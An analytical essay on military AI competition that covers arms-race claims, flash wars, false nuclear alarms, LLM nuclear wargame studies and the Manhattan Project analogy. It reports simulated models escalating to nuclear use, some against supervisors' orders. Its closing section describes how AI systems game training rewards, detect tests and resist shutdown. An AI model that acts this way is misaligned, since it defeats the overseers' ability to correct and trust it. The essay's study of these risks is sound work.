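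The American figures on size have changed a great deal since Scharre wrote. AI and command networks make up about 4% of the full 2027 budget request, and drones and defences against them make up another 5%. If Congress drops the one-time money, AI's share falls back to about 1%, which was Scharre's estimate in 2025. There is not enough evidence to judge the rival's growth.

### Who is reacting to whom?

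An arms race requires both fast growth and rivals who are responding to each other. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme meant to produce vast numbers of cheap, expendable drones, and presented it as a response to China. By 2025 it had no permanent office or steady funding, and members of Congress were complaining about its slow progress, according to Defense One (2026). The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and gave its work to the autonomous warfare group. If fear of China had been driving American spending on drones, the government would hardly have let its main response to China stall for two years.

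Officials gave a different reason for the much larger 2027 request. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present it, pointed to Ukraine, where large numbers of cheap drones fight each other and designs change within weeks. The Pentagon's budget document also cites lessons from recent wars. Ukraine had held off a larger army partly with hobbyists' racing drones, which eventually killed more soldiers than artillery did, and had used remote-controlled boats to keep Russia's Black Sea fleet pinned down. Any army watching this would have wanted drones and defences against them, regardless of what China was doing.

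The US Army plans to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, a little under $3,000 each. At that price, armed forces would probably buy a useful weapon in large numbers even without a rival. Cheap commercial parts have also let countries such as Turkey and Pakistan develop new weapons.

Project Maven began because the armed forces had collected more drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals than anyone could make sense of, according to General Jack Shanahan, who helped to set it up. The Pentagon gives a similarly practical reason for spending $46 billion on computing centres, that it is wasteful for its offices to keep buying processors separately, although it also promises an "enduring strategic advantage" in the budget document.

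Russia and Ukraine do respond directly to each other, often within weeks. Russian operators at first steered the Lancet drone by hand, and engineers later added software that can find targets, which helps when jamming cuts the link to the operator. But this adaptation between two armies at war is little evidence either way on whether Russia is racing the United States. Russian planners had already set a goal in 2014, before the full-scale invasion, of making 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. By 2018 Russia had tested an unmanned armoured vehicle in Syria, but it lost its signal and missed its targets.

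China is probably the strongest case of a country building military AI in reaction to the United States. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so its armed forces have had no urgent battlefield need for drones and have to plan for a hypothetical enemy. In 2017 the analyst Elsa Kania found that Chinese military writers were closely studying an American plan, announced in 2014, to offset rivals' strength with autonomy and other new technology. At a 2016 air show in Zhuhai, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison. The display could have been a response to the Americans, an advertisement for the supplier's drones, or both.

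The motives overlap in Washington too. The lessons from Ukraine seem urgent partly because American officers expect they may have to apply them against China. If China's forces stopped improving, the Pentagon would still want defences against small drones, which anyone can buy, and software to sort its drone video. It would have much less reason to speed up the Fury programme or stockpile long-range drones for the Pacific. Rivalry with China probably explains the most advanced American weapons, and the war in Ukraine explains most of the sudden growth.

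### What China appears to want

China's published plans emphasise spreading the use of AI, while many Americans who argue for racing assume that China is trying to build superhuman AI first. In August 2025 the Chinese government issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. Its targets include AI use in more than 70% of the relevant devices and services by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but none is for building superhuman AI. This looks like the adoption competition Scharre described, extended to the whole economy.

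Some Chinese companies do want to build human-level or superhuman AI. DeepSeek's founder has said that his goal is AI as capable as people, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Both firms have good engineers, and the government could adopt their goal later. In 2024 Xi called technology the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition, but that remark fits a contest over factories, chips and software at least as well as a contest to build one decisive AI system.

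Public plans are imperfect evidence, since a government with a secret crash programme would publish reassuring ones. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while expanding its work on them. Still, people who say China has such a programme for superhuman AI need positive evidence, and none has ever been made public for the claim Sam Altman made to American intelligence officials in 2017. Based on what is known, China's leaders more probably want widespread use of AI, strong armed forces and less dependence on American technology. An American official could reasonably worry about all of those aims without believing that China is about to build superhuman AI.

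### How well the denial has aged

Scharre's denial that armed forces are in an AI arms race is weaker than it was in 2021, when he could dismiss the idea because the sums were tiny. The American government has since asked for tens of billions of dollars, announced a separate command for autonomous warfare that should open in October 2027, and sped up production of one aircraft after seeing its Chinese counterpart. The case for calling this an arms race is strongest for autonomous weapons, but it still lacks proof that China's spending on them is growing as fast, and it depends partly on money Congress has not approved. It is now unclear whether the United States and China meet Wallace's test. Scharre also describes their rivalry as a security dilemma, which fits the evidence well.

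His denial is much more convincing about the spread of AI through the economy. As Michael Horowitz told the New York Times reporters, nobody talks about "an electricity arms race". The industrial revolution gives governments good reason to adopt a useful technology quickly, but doing so is not arming.

Companies are plainly racing to build superhuman AI, and at least some American officials think their country is too. There is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing. Even the $46 billion the Pentagon wants for computing is mainly to train and run AI for military and office work, and the budget document does not mention building superhuman AI. A crash programme in either country would change this judgement, especially if the other government found out about it.

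## How could competition in military AI cause a catastrophe?

Military AI could cause a disaster whether or not the rivalry behind it meets Wallace's test for an arms race. Armed forces are putting AI into weapons, decision-support systems and the networks that carry orders. A weapon might fail because its makers hurried, two automated forces might start fighting before anyone could stop them, or a leader might act on a false warning of nuclear attack. None of these requires superhuman AI, which people might lose control of altogether. Some could also happen to a country with no rival, so competition is only part of the cause.

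### Fielding weapons too early

Suppose a defence ministry believes that its rival will have a new attack drone within a year. The ministry sets an early deadline for its own drone, and the testers skip any tests that don't fit the schedule. The drone works well until it meets conditions nobody tested, such as heavy snow or disguised enemy trucks, and then it attacks the wrong people.

Machine learning makes such failures harder to foresee. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a machine-learning system learns its rules from examples, so engineers can't read through it to find out what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites a 2019 RAND assessment that found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Testing may have improved since then.

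Rare faults also take many tests to find. If a drone picks the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, 100 tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume that the tests resemble the battlefield, but flights over a desert range reveal little about how the drone would perform in snow.

The best-documented example of shortened testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous condition in which a descending rotor loses lift. In April 2000 an Osprey entered that condition and crashed, killing 19. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing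 the tests. The Osprey is good evidence that rushed testing can kill people, but it does little to show that arms races cause the rush, because this deadline came from the budget process and not from a foreign rival.

The usual reply is that commanders distrust unreliable weapons. Soldiers won't use a drone they think might turn on them, and armed forces often demand sturdier equipment than civilian buyers do, even if it is heavier or less convenient. Paul Scharre accepts this but notes that armed forces also tolerate accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, over 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war. The US submarine force has kept its accident rate extremely low with strict procedures, while the Soviet and Russian submarine force has done much worse, so a healthy fear of bad equipment seems to depend on the organisation.

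Commanders can also distrust a weapon only for faults they know about. A drone that fails once in 1,000 attacks will usually succeed hundreds of times first, and each success makes its users more confident. Slow military bureaucracy is not much protection either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight.

Most failures of this kind would kill a crew or some bystanders. To become a catastrophe, a failure would have to happen in many places at once or look like a deliberate attack. AI makes the first more likely, because a software fault may affect every drone in a fleet, while a tired pilot's mistake affects one aircraft. The second depends partly on whose forces are hit. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen.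 Nobody mistook this for an act of war because the victims were on the same side, but shooting down a Chinese jet near Taiwan could be mistaken for one.

This January, Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". His statement is the clearest sign that fear of a rival is lowering the Pentagon's standards, though it only shows his priorities and doesn't prove that anyone has skipped a particular test.

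### Fighting at machine speed

Some danger would remain even if every weapon worked as its designers intended. Two fleets might face each other in a crisis, each with systems that return fire automatically. If a radar error led one ship to fire a missile, the other fleet would fire back within seconds. The first fleet's software would correctly identify this as an attack and return fire, and the exchange would continue while the admirals were still trying to find out what had happened.

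As with arms spending in Richardson's equations, whether such an exchange dies out depends on how strongly each side responds. If each fleet answers every shot with 0.8 shots on average, one initial shot leads to about five in total. If each answers with 1.2, the twentieth reply contains about 38 shots and, at three seconds per reply, comes after a minute. Real ships would eventually run out of missiles, but many sailors would be dead by then.

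Competition is central to this danger because speed is valuable mainly against a fast opponent. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals let machines make decisions that were worse than human ones but faster. Some Chinese military writers expect a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to direct. Scharre told Rodriguez that the result could be a "flash war", a term modelled on the stock market's "flash crash".

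On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. American regulators found that one very large automated sell order had helped set off the fall. High-speed trading programs then bought and resold the same futures contracts among themselves, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds while their combined holdings barely changed. The slide in those contracts stopped after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

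A flash war would be worse than a flash crash in two ways. Scharre points out that nobody could impose a five-second pause on a war, because no authority stands above both sides. Losses such as a sunk ship also could not be reversed, whereas the stock exchanges cancelled thousands of the worst trades after the crash.

In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trading program can place thousands of orders without anything physically moving, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and a ship has to return to port for more missiles. A government can also switch off its own systems, although this is risky if its rival's are still running. The comparison fits cyberattacks best because they are software acting on other software, and Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in that area.

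Nothing like a flash war has happened so far. Armed forces have had air defences with an automatic mode since the 1980s but have rarely used it. When Scharre gave the interview in October 2025, people still steered most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, and he expected the shift to machine-speed warfare to take decades. Both sides used AI to find targets in this year's war between the United States and Iran, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. But finding targets quickly is different from automated forces reacting to each other, so the war provides little evidence about the danger of a flash war.

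The best objection is that governments want to control their own forces. A weapon that can start a war by itself endangers its owner, so governments have good reason to limit automatic fire to narrow tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles. Even if a clash at sea escalated within a minute, political leaders would still have to decide to turn it into a general war, and they would probably have hours or days to do so. A flash war therefore seems more likely to start a dangerous crisis than to quickly destroy two countries. The exception is a crisis in which one side fears that its nuclear forces are about to be attacked.

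### False alarms

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when the satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

Popular accounts probably go too far when they suggest, as they often do, that a different report from Petrov would almost certainly have led to a Soviet strike. Several senior people would still have had to act, and ground radars would soon have shown that no missiles were coming. But the senior people would have had only minutes to decide, at a very tense time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

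Scharre asks what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. It might have made the same mistake as the satellites, since nobody has real examples of a nuclear attack for an AI to learn from. Petrov relied on his idea of how a sensible enemy would behave, which wasn't in the sensor data. However, better image analysis might have recognised the sunlight and never raised the alarm. AI could well reduce false alarms but make people more likely to believe the ones that remain.

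This tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement is called automation bias. Scharre gives the example of Tesla drivers who died because they relied too much on the car's autopilot. Automation bias may also have contributed to the Patriot shootings in Iraq, since a Pentagon advisory panel later noted that the Army had trained the crews to trust the software. People can also make the opposite mistake. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was diving towards them.

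An alarm is less credible if an attack was unlikely before it sounded. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000,000** | 0.1% |
| **1 in 10,000** | 9% |
| **1 in 1,000** | 50% |
| **1 in 100** | 91% |

The same alarm from the same machine is almost certainly false in the first row and probably real in the last. Computers would produce false alarms even if countries were on friendly terms, but an arms race convinces leaders that the enemy may be planning to strike, which makes them more willing to act on a false alarm.

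Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared a surprise attack and used a computer system called VRYAN to estimate how likely one was. KGB officers abroad collected possible signs of preparation, such as growing stocks in blood banks and the movements of senior officials. Their superiors judged them by how much they sent in, so they sent in a lot of worthless information. A modern AI could handle far more data than VRYAN, but nobody could check whether an estimate of, say, a 70% chance of attack was accurate, because there is no record of past nuclear attacks to test it against.

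### Perimeter and nuclear command

The Soviet Union brought its "dead hand" system, officially called Perimeter, into service in 1985. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the general staff, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch special rockets. These would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

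Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, said that its planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. People kept the final decision, so Perimeter is a weaker precedent for automated launches than its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests. It may also have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch by mistake, because a leader who knows that retaliation will happen even if he dies can wait to see whether a warning is real. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it couldn't deter anyone, and a fault in its sensors during a crisis would have left the decision to a few isolated officers.

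The American armed forces are working on a command network meant to gather data from every service, use AI to interpret it and speed up commanders' decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that one of the network's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications. An AI's mistaken reading of ordinary military data could then reach the people who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, even if AI doesn't make that decision itself.

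There are also signs that armed forces are keeping AI out of nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers cites a study of over 9,000 Chinese military requests for proposals on AI projects, none of which were for nuclear decisions. But secret projects might not appear in such requests, and it may be harder to see the plans of a weaker state, which might be more tempted to automate these decisions.

### Could AI find the hidden missiles?

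The major nuclear powers hide some of their weapons on submarines so that they would survive a surprise attack, and Russia, China and North Korea also put missiles on trucks. Some fear that AI could find all of these weapons by combining faint signals from satellites, drones and underwater sensors. In a crisis, the temptation to strike first would then be as strong as if the missiles stood in the open.

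An attacker would have to find nearly all of the weapons at nearly the same time. If a state has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is about 35%. Raising the chance for each to 99% still leaves about a one in ten chance of missing at least one, and a single American missile submarine can carry around 90 warheads. Missile trucks are easier to see, but they move. During an incoming missile's half-hour flight, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of over 1,200 square kilometres, unless roads limited it or the attacker could track it throughout.

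James Fearon's reply in the paper by Rendall and colleagues rests on countermeasures, which would make the attacker's task even harder. States could build decoys, jam sensors or move their launchers more often. Submarines are hard to find at present. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

Fearon's reply is convincing for countries with large and varied forces, but less so for Britain, which normally has one missile submarine on patrol, or for North Korea, which has few launchers and little ability to protect them. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to launch. A submarine captain can't be sure nobody is tracking him, just as American analysts in 1960 couldn't be sure there were no missiles in Russian barns. A government that wrongly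 believed its submarines were exposed might let junior officers launch without orders from the capital.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

Since there has never been a nuclear crisis with AI advisers, researchers have tried to simulate one with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight imaginary countries interact for 14 turns, with the same model playing all eight. On each turn a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, all now well out of date, in scenarios that started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Most of the models escalated even from a peaceful start. The countries they played tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

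In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful scenario with a small model that had little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to its instructions, asking it to think privately about de-escalation before it acted. This cut the average escalation score by 57%. Making the model's answers less random cut it by up to 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But they tested only one model and didn't measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their goals. Equally short instructions could presumably make a model more aggressive, and officers who fear looking weak might write them.

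The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intended action, then secretly chose its actual one from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, including threats, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

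GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A player that is losing when the game ends has nothing to gain from patience, whereas a real leader who loses some territory still has a country to govern. The instructions also encouraged nuclear use. Claude justified one nuclear threat partly by citing a line in its instructions that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

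Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues got much milder results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), which used single questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, while recommendations to threaten their use ranged from 8 to 22% of answers across models.

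The two sets of results are closer than they look, partly because a small risk per decision can become a large one over a long crisis, whether people or machines are deciding. Payne's games had two players and averaged nearly 16 turns, so each involved about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. Repetition alone could therefore account for roughly half of Payne's 95%, and the deadlines and the back-and-forth between players may explain much of the rest.

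The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in strategy. The language a model reasons in can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which one side has nuclear weapons and the other can't retaliate. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

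These games can't show that a government would behave the same way. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) cautions that language models are not human decision-makers and that such experiments can't replace history or studies of people. A model has no family in the target area and no generals who disagree with it, and it knows of Hiroshima only through what people have written. It has also learned from much Cold War writing that treats battlefield nuclear weapons as usable. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers, though they cite an earlier war game between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

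The games are much better evidence about the models as advisers. An officer who asks a decision-support system for options will probably ask once, in one language, and won't see that the answer might have been different a minute later. Fujimoto and Benz also cite simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. An armed force that wanted to use such a system would need to test it under pressure and with deadlines, much as it should test a drone.

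### Would leaders listen to a machine?

AI Frontiers argues that the attention to AI and nuclear launches is misplaced because political leaders will never give up the power to order a launch. Leaders who wouldn't let a computer choose a judge are unlikely to let one start a nuclear war. Autocrats are even less likely to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that people will stay in control. There is also little military need for AI in nuclear launches. Armed forces want AI for finding moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons mostly have large targets that planners chose long ago.

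This is a strong argument that a government will not hand the decision to a machine. It is less reassuring about the risk of nuclear war, because a leader with ten minutes to decide depends on what the warning systems and advisers report. AI Frontiers accepts this and argues that AI makes it more likely that people will start a nuclear war.

One of its reasons is that AI helps to guide hypersonic gliders, weapons that manoeuvre on the way to their targets and that defenders may detect late. It estimates that these could leave a leader less than ten minutes to respond, down from 15 to 30. However, satellites that detect a rocket's heat would still pick up the launch, even if nobody could tell where the glider was going. Missiles from submarines close to the coast have also allowed very little warning for decades, so the gliders worsen an existing problem. States are building them largely to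 get past each other's defences.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, is more hopeful. She argues that advanced AI could make nuclear rivalry more stable by giving leaders a clearer picture, so that fewer conflicts start from miscalculation. AI might also be less prone than people to wishful thinking and panic in a crisis. There is some historical support for this argument, since spy satellites did more than anything else to dispel fears of a missile gap.

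Scharre gave Rodriguez a more recent example. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies saw the preparations and shared the evidence with allies. In Ukraine, drones now make it very hard to gather troops for an assault without the enemy noticing. If surprise attacks become harder, fewer governments may attempt them. But Russia's leaders judged badly and invaded even though the United States had detected their preparations.

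Surveillance software that finds a column of tanks preparing to invade makes war less likely, but the same software could also find a missile truck hidden in a forest, which may make war more likely. AI also makes military strength harder to compare. A government can count its rival's ships, but it can't easily tell whose drone software is better, and two governments that each think they have the advantage are more likely to fight. AI can also fake evidence. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images.

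### What competition adds

If AI ever made submarines easy to find, Britain and France would probably learn to track each other's, but neither would be worried. The same technology would be dangerous between the United States and China, so nearly all of the danger from tracking comes from rivalry. The same is true of machine-speed fighting, because two automated forces that never confront each other can't escalate.

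Competition is only partly responsible for early deployment. Budgets, ambitious officers and contractors with investors to satisfy would push unfinished weapons into service even without competition from China. A rival also gives armed forces one reason to test more carefully, since an enemy will look for ways to fool their software. On balance, fear of falling behind probably makes testing worse, but there is no good estimate of how much. False alarms and unreliable AI advice would also exist without a rival.

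Rivalry changes how governments respond when something goes wrong. In October 2001 a Ukrainian missile strayed during an exercise and destroyed a Russian airliner over the Black Sea, killing 78 people. The two countries were on good terms at the time. Ukraine compensated the families, and there was no military crisis. The Soviet fighter that shot down the Korean airliner in 1983 also did so by mistake, because Soviet officers took it for a spy plane. But President Reagan called the attack a massacre, Soviet leaders accused the Americans of a deliberate provocation, and Petrov's alarm went off less than four weeks later.

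## Would a state project to build superhuman AI repeat the Manhattan Project?

The weapons and warning systems that armed forces are automating today could do great harm without being smarter than the people who use them. Some Americans want their government to go much further and build superhuman AI before China does, in what they call a new Manhattan Project. It would differ from the original in most respects, though the name suggests a clear goal, a huge budget and a quick American success. It would be more likely to repeat the original's mistakes about rivals and secrecy than to match its technical achievement.

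### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a state project in June 2024. He expected AI that does AI research to take a state from human-level to superhuman AI very quickly. Superhuman AI, he wrote in a passage quoted by Katzke and Futerman, would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He thought no government would leave it to start-ups. He predicted that by 2028 at the latest, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site and the country would build an enormous data centre at record speed.

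Aschenbrenner argued partly on safety grounds that only a country with a long lead could slow down at the critical moment to make its AI controllable. With such a lead, he argued, the United States could also oversee an international safety agreement. He feared that a dictatorship with superhuman AI could make its rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call that fear reasonable.

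In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI as capable as people. In March 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to scientific research, using the government's laboratories, supercomputers and data. It is closer to Scharre's adoption competition than to a crash programme for superhuman AI.

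### How far AI resembles the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that compare AI with nuclear technology. Researchers usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, matter a great deal to military power, and could do enormous good or harm, but they also repeatedly find the same differences between the two.

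| | The atomic bomb in 1942 | Superhuman AI today |
|---|---|---|
| **End point** | A test explosion would prove success | Experts disagree about what would count |
| **Scarce materials** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, many of them from Taiwan |
| **Secrecy** | Remote sites and strict censorship | Products on public sale and data centres visible from space |
| **Ownership** | The government paid for and directed the work | Private companies do most of it |
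| **Civilian uses** | Few at the time | Throughout the economy |
| **Copying** | A stolen design still needed factories | A stolen model is a file that runs on enough chips |

How clearly a project's goal is defined affects what its funding can achieve. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had done most of the necessary science by 1942. The remaining problems, such as separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, were very hard but well defined. The first test, in July 1945, showed that the project had succeeded. Human-level AI has no comparable test. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think it has already arrived, while many others expect it within a decade. A project with such a vague goal could easily declare success too early or never know when to stop, and its rival would find it just as hard to tell when to worry.

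In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas use "runway" for the stage at which scientists understand a problem well enough for a huge engineering effort to finish the job. They argue that if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. The Pentagon made this mistake with AI when it spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a programme that came far too early.

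In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached its runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. They also assumed that only a rich government could afford an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or about $80 billion a year at 0.4% of American GDP. American technology companies invested almost four times that in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. This weakens the case for a state project, because an American one would largely take over work that companies already finance, whereas only the government could have paid for the bomb in 1942. The spending doesn't prove that the runway exists, since investors can all be wrong and much of the equipment runs existing products.

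AI most resembles the bomb in its dependence on a key material, in this case advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should track these chips as they track enriched uranium, because few companies can make them and AI's performance depends heavily on how many a developer has. But Hatz reports that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that once somebody releases a trained model, controls on chips may do much less to contain it. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people eventually build superhuman AI on ordinary hardware.

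AI is much easier to copy than an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 and still needed four years to produce one. A thief who stole a trained AI model could use it as soon as he had enough chips. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is implausible that such secrets could be kept from a superpower. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would send much of the talent abroad.

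Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which private firms built piecemeal and governments regulated later. The comparison suggests that a state might not need to own AI to use it in war. The American government needs electricity to make bombers, but it buys the electricity and keeps only the final steps of the bomber's design secret. The comparison works if AI is one of many ingredients in a weapon, but works badly if a single AI system could design the weapons, plan the campaign and run both, as Aschenbrenner expected.

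### Lessons that survive the differences

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and stability and examples of policies that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. In her account, the comparison works worst when people copy nuclear institutions directly, whereas lessons about how people behave under secrecy and fear depend much less on the physics.

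Toby Ord drew one such lesson from the Soviet spies. Some people propose leaving most safety research until just before superhuman AI arrives, when researchers will know what they are dealing with, and relying on secrecy to keep rivals behind in the meantime. Ord thinks the main ideas would leak even under security as strict as at Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for the safety research.

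Martin and Halina see another similarity in how little influence the Manhattan Project's scientists had over politicians' use of the bomb once it worked, even though they had foreseen much of the danger, including the arms race. Joseph Rotblat could leave the project, but he found that he could not change it. A researcher who joins a state AI project to make it safer should expect to have similarly little influence.

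The nuclear record is also discouraging for Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from strength. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the American offer of international control in 1946 because it saw the offer as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could well see a safety agreement the same way if the United States wrote it after winning the AI race.

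### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from premises that its supporters accept. They assume that superhuman AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. On these assumptions, the Chinese government would expect a successful American project to leave it defenceless, perhaps even without a working nuclear deterrent. It would therefore have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project finished.

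If these premises hold, the United States could avoid the danger in only a few ways. China might not understand what superhuman AI would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. China might not know how close the Americans were, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that requires a close race, in which either side would risk losing if it slowed down for safety. Chinese spying wouldn't remove the danger either, because China would keep up if it could steal the work and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

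The same premises make losing control more dangerous. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. It would have to improve extremely fast to get ahead of every rival before they could respond, which would leave its developers very little time to check each new version. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over China, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

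This argument is very strong against anyone who holds both premises. It does not apply to someone who expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage. However, that person has to give up most of the reason to race, because rivals would have time to catch up.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments are in a trust dilemma, where each state arms only if it expects its rival to arm, as in one version of the earlier game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a government should hold back if *p* is above one in nine, even if it is nearly 90% sure that its rival is racing.

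That result depends heavily on the 2. A government that felt sure of controlling its AI would value being the only owner much more.

| Value of being the only one to race | Hold back if the rival's chance of holding back is above |
|---|---|
| **2** | 11% |
| **8** | 33% |
| **9.5** | 67% |
| **11** | Never |

In the last row, the trust dilemma has become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of the disagreement about racing is about this one number, which depends on how likely the winner is to keep control and to escape an attack.

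Katzke and Futerman also explain why a rational government might race despite the danger. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superhuman AI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If it regards any Chinese success as no better than extinction, it will build. It would decide not to if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, or if evidence showed that racing had raised the chance of losing control to 25%. The calculation leaves out everybody else. A Brazilian might reasonably regard Chinese dominance as bad but far better than extinction, and would share the 10% risk without having any say.

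Hendrycks and colleagues recount that, during the first Manhattan Project, Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher.

### How people could lose control

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues warn that racing carries three risks: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of AI. Losing control would be a new danger, and they think it could be far worse than the others because humanity might not survive it.

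The problem begins in training, where developers reward a system for results that stand in for what they want. A capable system often finds some other way to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of why the system behaves well, since many different goals could produce it. Recent models can often detect when somebody is testing them, which makes the tests less reassuring. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a superhuman AI could come into conflict with people even if it had no hostility towards them.

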